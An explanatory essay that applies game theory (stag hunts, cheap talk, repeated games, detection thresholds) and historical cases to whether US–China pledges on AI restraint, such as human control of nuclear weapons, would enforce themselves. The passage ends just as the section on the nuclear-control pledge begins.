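# Which US–China agreements on AI restraint would enforce themselves?

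## What makes an agreement between rivals enforce itself?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because doing so serves its own interest, with no outside enforcer. Economists developed the idea for deals that no court will uphold, and scholars of international relations apply it to treaties. The governments of the United States and China might each want the other to accept limits on artificial intelligence (AI), such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons or pausing the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No court or police force can make either government honour such a pledge. Each must also consider that the other's promise may be insincere, since a government that plans to cheat can sign too.

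States sometimes cooperate even though no higher authority can enforce their agreements. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) examines why cooperation emerges in some cases and not others, and lists the means states use: tacit cooperation, formal negotiation, and international regimes, which are standing rules for a field such as trade. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser 1980) gives part of the answer with a rule for private parties. Each party decides alone whether to continue, and it stops exactly when the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the discounted value of everything it expects to gain by continuing. For example, if cheating would bring in 10 now, a party will keep its word if it values the continuing relationship at 12, but not if it values it at 8.

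*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies the idea to environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. One of its models determines the number of signatories and the terms of the treaty together; the other treats the treaty as an infinitely repeated game. This section starts with a single round, which is enough to show why some promises hold and others do not.

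The central tool is the Nash equilibrium, which the scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics defines as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy is optimal against the others' strategies. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy alone. If an agreement is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one party gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. But an agreement can be a Nash equilibrium and still fall apart, for reasons the stag hunt below illustrates.

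### Four games and what a promise does in each

Suppose each government can either restrain, which means keeping the pledge, or defect, which means breaking it, openly or in secret. A side gets C when both restrain, T when it alone defects, R when both defect and S when it alone restrains. The first payoff in each cell goes to the United States.

| | China restrains | China defects |
|---|---|---|
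| US restrains | C, C | S, T |
| US defects | T, S | R, R |

The order of the four payoffs determines which game the two sides are in. The numbers below are only illustrations.

The easiest problem is pure coordination. Two navies want an emergency radio link, and each must tune to one of two frequencies. If they choose the same one, each gets 3; otherwise each gets 0. (Neither frequency counts as restraint or defection, so the letters do not apply.) If both guess, they match half the time and average 1.5 each. If one navy tells the other "we will listen on the first frequency", both get 3.

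*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why this works with two tests for any non-binding message that does not itself change the payoffs. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The radio message is self-committing because a navy that expects to find the other on the first frequency wants to be there too. It is also self-signalling, because a navy that plans to use the second frequency gains nothing by sending the other to the first. In the paper's example, two colleagues choose among four restaurants, three good ones and a poor one at the railway station. Without talking, they might follow local habit and meet at the station, for a payoff of 1 each, whereas a word in the car park beforehand gets them to a good restaurant, for a payoff of 3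 each.

In a harmony game, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Suppose a government that expects restraint gets 4 (C) by restraining and 3 (T) by defecting, while one that expects defection gets 2 (S) by restraining and 1 (R) by defecting. Both sides would restrain even without a promise, so a pledge to do so is safe but achieves little on its own.

A promise is just as idle in the prisoner's dilemma, where T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 1. If the other side restrains itself, a side gets 4 by defecting and 3 by restraining itself too. If the other side defects, it gets 2 by defecting and 1 by restraining itself. Both sides therefore defect and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners choose high or low effort in a joint project, and they cannot talk their way out of the dilemma. A promise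 of high effort fails both tests, since the speaker wants the other to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, and she has no reason to follow through. A listener who believes the promise learns only that cheating now gives 4 instead of 2.

Farrell and Rabin note, however, that experiments suggest people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they like cooperating with a partner who cooperates. The payoffs have to include everything a player cares about. If embarrassment or lost goodwill lowered a government's payoff by 2 when it broke its word to a partner that kept its own, T would fall from 4 to 2 and the game would become a stag hunt.

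In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. Suppose a government that expects its rival to show restraint gets C = 4 by restraining itself and T = 3 by defecting, so it has no reason to cheat. If it expects its rival to defect, it gets S = 0 by restraining itself and R = 2 by defecting, so it defects too. Mutual restraint and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, and which one the two sides reach depends on what each expects of the other.

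How confident must a government be? Suppose that the United States puts the probability of China's restraint at p. Its expected payoffs are:

- from restraint: pC + (1−p)S
- from defection: pT + (1−p)R

Restraint is at least as good when p(C−T) ≥ (1−p)(R−S). Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which restraining is the best choice:

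p ≥ (R−S) / ((R−S) + (C−T))

With the numbers above, this is 2 / (2 + 1), or two thirds. At p = 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and defection 2.6, so a government that thinks its rival will probably keep the pledge still does better by breaking its own. This is why a stag hunt needs assurance even though neither side is tempted to exploit the other.

To lower the threshold, assurance has to reduce R−S, the loss from misplaced trust, or increase C−T, what a side gives up by defecting on a partner who restrains. If early warning or a fallback plan raised S from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. Cutting T from 3 to 2 would have the same effect.

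Payoffs also depend partly on what governments believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, the same moratorium can be a harmony game, a stag hunt or a race that neither side will leave, depending largely on how bad the two governments think a loss of control would be. In another case, the leading state prefers to pause and the trailing state prefers to race. The symmetrical table above cannot represent that case, which limits what the simple games can show about two unequal rivals.

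### Can a promise carry information?

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought that talking does not solve a stag hunt, even when doubt is the only obstacle. Talking would solve it if each government's announcement that it will restrain raised the other's confidence in it above two thirds, since both would then restrain. *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Aumann, 1990) uses a stag hunt with C = 9, T = 8, R = 7 and S = 0, which has a confidence threshold of seven eighths.

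His argument also works with the smaller numbers. A government that intends to restrain gets 4 if the other side restrains and 0 if it does not. A government that intends to defect gets 3 if the other side restrains and 2 if it does not. Both want the other side to restrain, so both will make the same promise, and the listener learns nothing from it about which kind of government it faces. If the listener put the chance of restraint at one half before the promise, it should still put it at one half afterwards, which is too low to make restraint the better choice. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing, because a government that is believed does best to keep its word, but it is not self-signalling. Aumann concluded that an agreement of this sort "conveys no information about what the players will do". He used "self-enforcing" more strictly than Telser did, requiring that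 a promise be worth keeping and also give the other side a reason to believe it.

Farrell and Rabin accept this logic but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt the stag. They point out that a rational listener could always treat every message as noise. They expect talk to help partly because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

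Farrell had earlier given a more specific reply, which depends on when the speaker decides how to act. Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker chooses its action before its message, but less clearly so if it sends the message first, because a speaker that expects to be believed then has a good reason to show restraint.

Aumann's argument also requires T to be greater than R, so that a defector gains from the other side's restraint, and some stag hunts don't meet this requirement. Where T equals R, a government that plans to defect does not care what the other side does, so it has no motive to deceive it. Agreements can sometimes remove the motive to deceive. Discussing firms that collude on output, Farrell and Rabin observe that an invitation to cooperate becomes self-signalling if the later punishment leaves a cheater sufficiently worse off than if cooperation had never begun. In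 the stag hunt above, suppose that cheating a partner who complied brings a penalty worth 2. T drops from 3 to 1, which is below R. A government that plans to defect would now prefer that the other side did not trust it, so a promise of restraint becomes evidence of its intentions. The confidence threshold also falls, from two thirds to two fifths.

### What people do after they talk

Experiments on Aumann's question have produced differing results. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested students in Barcelona over ten rounds, reshuffling the anonymous pairs each round. One player in each pair sent a written slip stating an intended move, and then both players chose. Charness set C, T and R at 90, 80 and 70 pesetas and S at 50, 10 or 0. By the formula above, these values of S give confidence thresholds of two thirds, six sevenths and seven eighths respectively.

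Senders promised restraint in 315 of 330 pairings. After those promises, senders and receivers each chose restraint 94% of the time, compared with 35% for players without messages. Making trust riskier had little effect.

Simple honesty does not explain this. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a control, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of all choices were cooperative. There is some support for Farrell's distinction between deciding before and after speaking. When everyone knew that senders had to fix their move before writing the slip, most senders still promised restraint, but the share of restraint after such a promise was only 52%. It ranged from 7% in one group of six players to 100% in another, and Charness found no statistically significant difference between these results and those without messages.

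Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, got a much bleaker result. Their 160 subjects in Manchester played ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In the sessions with messages, both players announced a move at the same time by computer. The study used two games. T equalled R in the first (C = 1000, T = R = 800, S = 0) and exceeded R in the second (C = 1000, T = 900, R = 700, S = 0), so Aumann's argument applied only to the second. Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games and mostly defected. With messages, their behaviour differed sharply between the games. When T equalled R, both players promised restraint 148 times and both kept the promise 137 times, or 93%. When T exceeded R, they exchanged the same promises 130 times and both kept them only 32 times, or 25%.

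Talk even did some harm in the game with T above R, raising the share of pairs in which one player restrained and the other defected, from 27% to 47%. Given how the other players behaved, the most profitable strategy in that game was to promise restraint and then defect.

A more recent paper, *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024), also tests the effect of unequal gains. In its experiment, 136 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, played 15 rounds with changing partners. Both players gained from mutual restraint in one version and only one did in the other, although the total gain was the same. The table gives the share of pairs in which both players showed restraint. Agranov's figures cover the last five rounds, and Charness gives two slightly different figures for play without messages.

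| Experiment | No messages | One player sends a message | Both send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, T above R | 16–19% | 86% | – |
| Clark and colleagues, T equal to R | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, T above R | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Agranov, both gain | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, only one gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

The confidence threshold explains how the Barcelona and Manchester results fit together. In both Charness's riskiest game and Clark and colleagues' game with T above R, restraint is the better choice only for a player who is more than seven-eighths confident that the other will restrain. Across Charness's games, senders who promised restraint delivered it 94% of the time, so it made sense to trust them. In Manchester, slightly less than half of players restrained after both had promised to, so it made sense to distrust the promise. Each group's expectations matched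 its behaviour, as one would expect in a game with two equilibria. Talk can move a group towards either equilibrium, and Aumann's argument explains why it does so less reliably when a cheat profits from the other side's trust.

The form of the talk also seems to matter, but results on one-way and two-way messages conflict. One-way messages did better in Agranov's game with equal gains. Two-way messages did better in an older experiment reported by Charness, with T equal to R, where 53% of pairs reached mutual restraint after one message and 90% after two. The content of the message may also matter. In *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, Dugar and Shahriar (2018) found that bare statements of intention did not raise efficiency in their stag hunts. When players could write whatever they liked, most gave a reason for choosing the better outcome.

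These percentages don't carry over to governments. The players were students or online workers playing for a few dollars, and they changed partners between rounds, so they couldn't build reputations. Governments can, which should make their promises more effective. But in a joint pledge both governments send messages, one may have settled its policy before its diplomats speak, and their gains are unlikely to be equal. The laboratory evidence suggests that a promise alone has less effect under those conditions. The safest inference is that talk usually helps players cooperate in a stag hunt, especially when a player who plans to cheat would gain nothing from being trusted, and that it has almost no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

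### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

International relations scholars came to classify games in a similar way. For years, many of them treated every failure of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, called this a mistake and showed that coordination games have very different properties. The field now commonly separates coordination problems from collaboration problems. In a coordination problem, both states want to avoid some outcome, such as two ships colliding, and any convention that both know will work. Neither gains by departing from it, so neither has to monitor the other. In a collaboration problem, both states want an outcome that they will miss if each pursues only its own interest, so they need formal arrangements to monitor each other and make compliance worthwhile.

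The distinction matters for institutional design because inspectors are unnecessary in coordination problems, but an informal agreement won't hold in collaboration problems, where each side is tempted to cheat. The stag hunt falls between the two. Neither side is tempted to cheat if it expects the other to cooperate, but a convention alone may not make them confident enough of that.

Even coordination can be difficult when the sides disagree about which option to choose. Suppose that one navy already has equipment for the first frequency and the other for the second, so that a match is worth 2 to the side that gets its way and 1 to the other. Once they have agreed on a frequency, neither wants to switch. But if each announces its own favourite, as Farrell and Rabin note of a similar game, the two messages cancel out, and the two sides can lose much of what they stood to gain while they argue.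 With enough rounds of talk, though, each side can expect at least what it would get by giving in, which here is 1.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in most attempts at international cooperation, states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then face the problem of enforcing it, which he models as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Earlier theorists held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat then has more to lose. Fearon agrees that this helps enforcement, but argues that it can also make bargaining harder. When a deal will last for decades, its terms matter more, so each side has a reason to hold out for better ones, and agreement may come late.

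The absence of an AI pledge is therefore weak evidence that one would fail. Washington and Beijing might both be willing to honour a limit on frontier AI and still spend years arguing over where to set it, since one level could favour the side that is ahead and another the side that is behind. Quick agreement is equally weak evidence that a pledge would hold. Two governments may sign at once because the terms suit both of them, or because neither expects the text to constrain it.

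Whether a pledge would hold depends on what a side would gain by cheating, whether the other side would notice, and what the cheat would lose afterwards. The gain from cheating once is T−C, which is negative in the harmony game and the stag hunt and positive in the prisoner's dilemma. Where it is negative, there is no temptation to cheat, and only the stag hunt's problem of confidence remains. Where it is positive, the pledge depends on detection and later losses. A government that can cheat unnoticed keeps the gain without any later loss. If cooperation collapses, each later round brings R instead of C, and that loss weighs more heavily on a government that cares about the future. The compliance condition for repeated dealings combines all three factors in a single inequality.

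## When can repetition and reciprocity replace an enforcer?

The United States and China expect to deal with each other for decades, so each can make its later conduct depend on what the other does now. Suppose they play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once a year, with C = 3, T = 4, R = 2 and S = 1. A government that secretly breaks an AI pledge gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year if the other side finds out and stops restraining itself.

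Game theorists have studied two simple ways of making that threat. Under grim trigger, a side restrains until the other defects once, and then it defects forever. Under tit-for-tat, a side restrains in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Tit-for-tat became famous in 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both of which it won.

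Grim trigger threatens a harsher punishment than tit-for-tat, but the threat is hard to believe. After a collapse, both governments would rather return to a payoff of 3 than stay at 2, and each knows this about the other. Under tit-for-tat, a government that cheats and then returns to restraint suffers one round of retaliation before the other side cooperates again.

Both strategies belong to a much larger family. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In this game a side can always secure 2 by defecting, so permanent restraint, which gives each side 3, qualifies. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, as are many patterns in between, so the theorem shows that restraint is possible between patient rivals but not that it is likely.

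### How much detection does restraint need?

Two quantities decide whether the threat is large enough. The weight of the future, δ, is how much a side values the next round relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. The detection chance, d, is the probability that the other side discovers a violation in the round it happens. The compliance condition can be derived in four steps if we assume that a detected violation ends cooperation for good, as under grim trigger, and that one missed in its own round is never discovered.

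1. A side that keeps the pledge gets C in every round. The sum C + δC + δ²C + … equals C/(1−δ).
2. A side that cheats once gets T now. With probability d the other side notices, and the cheat gets R from the next round on, worth δR/(1−δ). With probability 1−d cooperation continues, worth δC/(1−δ).
3. Keeping the pledge is at least as good when C/(1−δ) ≥ T + δ[dR + (1−d)C]/(1−δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and collecting terms gives **δd(C−R) ≥ (1−δ)(T−C)**.

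The left side of the inequality is the expected loss from the end of the other government's cooperation, and the right side is the immediate gain from cheating. The same inequality applies to a government that plans to cheat in every round until someone notices.

With C = 3, T = 4 and R = 2, a government with δ = 0.9 values keeping the pledge at 30. Cheating once is worth 31 if undetected (4 now, then 0.9 × 30) and 22 if detected (4 now, then 0.9 × 20). The government would gain 1 or lose 8, so a detection chance of about 11% a round is enough to deter it. A government with δ = 0.6 values keeping the pledge at 7.5, an undetected violation at 8.5 and a detected one at 7. It would gain 1 or lose only 0.5, so deterring it takes a detection chance of about 67%. Below δ = 0.5, cheating is worth more than keeping the pledge even if detection is certain.

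Now cut T from 4 to 3.2, so that cheating brings in only 0.2.

| Weight of the future (δ) | Detection needed when T = 4 | Detection needed when T = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.4 | no chance is enough | 30% |

The level of detection needed to deter cheating falls in proportion to the gain from cheating. If negotiators cannot agree on inspectors for an AI pledge, they can instead make cheating less useful, for instance by dividing a large commitment into small steps so that no single violation gains much.

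Milder retaliation gives a cheat much less to lose, so deterring it requires a higher chance of detection. With δ = 0.9 and T = 4, the required chance rises from 11% to about 56% if a detected violation brings one round of tit-for-tat instead of permanent collapse. Governments seldom break off all cooperation forever over one violation, so the percentages in the table are minimums.

Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane made many of the same points without algebra. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), they listed four things that help the prospect of future dealings promote cooperation: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when others change course.

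### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments can't run forever, so after each round a random draw with a known probability decides whether the same pair plays again. That probability serves as δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016; final version in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, 2018) surveyed these experiments, pooling 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Players always learned what their partner had done, so d was 1.

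The table shows the share of people who restrained in the first round of a game. Each person played a series of games, usually with a new partner each time. The last column covers the treatments in which restraint was the best choice even for a player who thought their partner was equally likely to always defect or to play grim trigger.

| | Restraint cannot be an equilibrium | Restraint can be an equilibrium | Restraint is best even at 50–50 odds |
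|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% | 54% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% | 56% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% | 63% |

Cooperation declined as players gained experience if the compliance condition failed. When it held, about half of the players cooperated, though rates ranged from very low to very high across treatments. The condition is therefore close to necessary for cooperation but far from sufficient.

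Dal Bó and Fréchette trace much of the variation to doubt about the partner, which can remain even when repetition removes the temptation to cheat. They point out that, for patient players, a repeated prisoner's dilemma is in a way a coordination game. In the worked example at δ = 0.9, two grim-trigger players get 30 each and two permanent defectors get 20 each. If a grim-trigger player meets a permanent defector, the defector gets 22 and the grim-trigger player gets 19. These payoffs form a stag hunt, with a confidence threshold of 11% at δ = 0.9 and 67% at δ = 0.6 (the match with the detection chances above is an accident of these payoffs). In the pooled data, high cooperation appeared only where this threshold was low.

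Three strategies that theorists write about, permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, account for most behaviour in nearly all the treatments for which the survey has estimates. One treatment, run by Dreber and colleagues in 2008 with δ = 0.75, had payoffs in the same proportions as the worked example. The estimated shares were 40% tit-for-tat, 30% permanent defection and 21% grim trigger, though only 22 people took part.

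One reason for caution in applying these results to governments is that much of the effect depended on players' experience. The survey's statistical model predicts that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 lifts cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Washington and Beijing will not get fifteen attempts at an AI pledge, though they know far more about each other than two anonymous students do.

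### Last rounds, false alarms and slow discovery

If both sides know which round is the last, neither can threaten to retaliate after it, so both defect in that round. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they also have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared open-ended games with games of known length and the same expected number of rounds, and found significantly more cooperation in the open-ended ones. Even when the length is known, real players typically cooperate for a while and stop near the end. A government that expects very advanced AI to settle the rivalry for good may believe that a final round is coming.

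False alarms can end cooperation even when nobody cheats. Suppose that each round carries a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has broken the pledge and stops cooperating for good (grim trigger). Over ten rounds, the chance that a mistake ends cooperation is 40%. The risk of false alarms also makes the pledge worth less to honest parties, so they have less to lose by cheating. With δ = 0.9 and T = 4, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11% to about 21%.

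Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem among firms in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms agree to hold back output but see only the market price. A low price may mean somebody has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms respond to a sufficiently low price with a temporary price war, even though each knows that probably nobody cheated. If they excused low prices, cheating would carry no penalty.

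Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If China wrongly believes that the United States defected last year, it defects this year. The United States copies that defection next year, just as China returns to restraint, and the two keep alternating, with an average payoff of 2.5 each instead of 3. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). A generous version of tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished. A contrite version accepts retaliation for its own accidental defection without retaliating in turn. Generosity did very well against players who had not adapted to errors, and contrition did even better once the others had adapted.

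Their errors were mistakes in carrying out a choice, and contrition works for those. A government whose laboratory breaks a limit against orders can admit it and accept a penalty. But contrition cannot fix a false alarm, because the accused side has done nothing wrong. The remaining option is generosity, but forgiving one detected violation in ten raises the detection chance needed under tit-for-tat from 56% to 62%.

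People seem to adopt forgiving strategies on their own when choices can be changed by accident. In an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each player's choice. With these errors, 74% of players used strategies that tolerate or forgive a defection, compared with 47% without them. Many players still cooperated despite the errors. Across the surveyed experiments, noise did not always reduce cooperation, although in some settings players found cooperation hard to sustain to the end.

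Slow discovery helps the cheater even if discovery is certain. A side that cheats for k rounds before the other notices gets T in each of those rounds and R in every later one, so restraint is at least as good as cheating only if δ^k ≥ (T−C)/(T−R). With T = 4, that fraction is one half. The other side then has to discover the violation within six rounds at δ = 0.9, and within one round at δ = 0.6. This assumes that the other side can still retaliate once it discovers the violation. For some AI pledges, the tighter limit may be the response window, the time a side has to answer a secret violation before the violator's advantage becomes decisive.

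### Two Cold War pledges without inspectors

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva, though no treaty required them to. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests for a year if the Soviet Union did too, and the Soviet government stopped after two last tests in early November.

Each side could detect most of the other's important nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris, which American aircraft had used to detect the first Soviet test in 1949. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and American physicists calculated in 1959 that setting one off in a large cavity could muffle the shock. Either side could also hide its preparations for a series of tests.

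Both sides' commitments weakened before testing resumed. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of 1959, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In late August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. More than fifty tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off.

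The United States answered with an underground test within two weeks, but it did not begin a series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet government therefore gained from leaving first, because it had prepared while the other side held back. It also knew that the world would notice at once and that the Americans would retaliate. In the compliance condition, d was 1 for these tests, and the pledge still failed because T−C had become large relative to what the Soviet government expected from continued restraint. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The treaty the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out the underground tests they could not reliably detect.

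The arms cuts of 1991 went better. On 27 September, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make most of the cuts depend on its answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced very similar steps on 5 October.

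Outsiders could observe much less here than in the test moratorium. Satellites could watch bombers and bases, but nobody outside could count the warheads in a Soviet depot or confirm that workers had dismantled them, and the two announcements provided for no inspections. The pledges held at first because neither side had much to gain by breaking them. With the Warsaw Pact gone, American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost its purpose, and Soviet leaders wanted scattered warheads back under secure control as their country broke up. For these weapons, the situation in 1991 looked more like a harmony game than a prisoner's dilemma, and an American promise not to exploit a Soviet withdrawal made it easier for Moscow to follow.

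Neither government formally ended the initiatives. The United States removed most of the weapons within about a year. Russia withdrew large numbers too, but US officials later complained that it had not kept all its promises, particularly on warheads for ground forces. Russia had come to value tactical nuclear weapons more as its conventional forces declined, and outsiders still could not verify its cuts. The 1991 cuts are therefore poor evidence that reciprocity can restrain a government tempted to break its promises. The temptation was small when the cuts began, and Russia's compliance came into doubt as the temptation grew.

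### The trade truce and the chip curbs

The trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025 is a more recent test, and it bears directly on AI. Each government then suspended measures that it could restore at will. China suspended for a year its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. The US government suspended its 50% Affiliates Rule, which extends export controls to affiliates of firms already on its lists.

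The two leaders later extended the truce to 10 January 2027, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both sides followed through in early November 2026. Washington extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China took matching steps on tariffs, port fees and named American companies, which Ma (2026) lists in *China extends pause on US tariffs*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

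These formal terms came with an unwritten bargain. Washington was to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). US officials had already complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Slow shipments are ambiguous, like the signals firms receive in Green and Porter's model, because China could be deliberately restricting supply or have a backlog of licences.

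On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new chip curbs. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

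China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the curbs went against the leaders' understandings. "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures", it said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause in its minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the pause to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The concession was limited, since general licensing rules and a ban on sales to US military users stayed in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

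Beijing's patience resembles generous tit-for-tat. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, as saying that different US agencies have "different practices" and that China was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted. If the curbs came from one faction, immediate retaliation might punish the wrong people. But other explanations also fit. Xi has domestic reasons to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the same outlet that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

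Both sides have made new moves since. On 25 November Washington announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods. Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* describes that level as in line with the earlier agreement, though the rate could double if talks collapse. On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced robots, with licences required from 29 December, according to KBC's *US issues rare warning over risks of doing business in China*. Hours later, three US agencies warned American companies about the risks of operating in China, and the next day Beijing "strongly opposed" the warning, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

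It is hard to say whether the robot controls were retaliation, because they apply to every country and Beijing justified them on national security grounds. Zhao nonetheless described them to Al-Eqtisadiah as a message that China has leverage beyond rare earths (*Robot export curbs show Trump that China holds strong cards*, 2026).

In early December 2026 the truce was still in force, with talks on renewal ahead. Reciprocity had held where each government could name a measure, suspend it and see whether the other did the same. It had done much less to uphold the unwritten understanding about chips, although the breach was public from the first day. This was partly because the two sides never had to agree on what would count as a breach.

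The value of continued cooperation may also be falling. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* quotes Trump as saying that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months. If he is right (no independent estimate supports the date), China's main threat will weaken. In the worked example, halving C−R from 1 to 0.5 raises the minimum weight on the future needed to sustain restraint from one half to two thirds, even when every violation is detected.

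### Should AI pledges depend on trade?

The chips-for-minerals bargain already links two issues, and either government could link AI pledges to trade in the same way. Axelrod and Keohane discussed such linkage in 1985 as a way for a state to gain leverage by making its conduct on one issue depend on what others do on another. They also noted that linkage does not always help cooperation.

A numerical example of the compliance condition shows the trade-off. Suppose that δ = 0.6, that every violation is detected, and that each of two pledges has C = 3 and R = 2. The first pledge has T = 4 and holds on its own, because the future loss from cheating is 0.6 and the weighted gain is 0.4. The second has T = 4.8 and fails on its own, because the weighted gain is 0.72 and the future loss is still 0.6. If any violation ended both pledges, a cheater would break both at once, gaining 1.12 and losing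 1.2. The pair therefore holds, because the first pledge's surplus of 0.2 exceeds the second's shortfall of 0.12.

If the temptation in the second pledge is greater still, say T = 6, the total gain rises to 1.6 and the pair fails, including the first pledge, which would have held by itself. Linking agreements also spreads accidental collapses. Suppose that in any year an AI pledge has a 1% chance of collapsing and a trade truce a 10% chance, each for reasons unrelated to the other. If the two are separate, the AI pledge has a 90% chance of surviving ten years. If the collapse of either brings down both, that chance drops to about 32%.

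Linkage therefore suits a pledge that both sides want but are too tempted to break, provided that the issue it is linked to is steadier. US–China trade is hardly steady at the moment, since the two governments renew their truce two months at a time. If neither side gains by breaking a pledge, linking it to another issue only adds risk. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, similarly argues that shared vulnerability could make a channel for reporting AI incidents self-enforcing, even though a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to achieve its aims, but it does not test that claim.

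Neither government has yet openly made AI safety talks depend on the chip dispute. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, The Business Times expected the dispute to affect the first round of talks. At the summit, three days after the curbs, both leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But such a promise is easy to make, and Beijing has previously suspended military talks with Washington over disputes about other matters.

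## Why would either side keep the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons?

The narrowest AI pledge between the two governments dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words in English and lists them among the meeting's "common understandings". Both governments also said the leaders had stressed the need for prudence in developing military AI.

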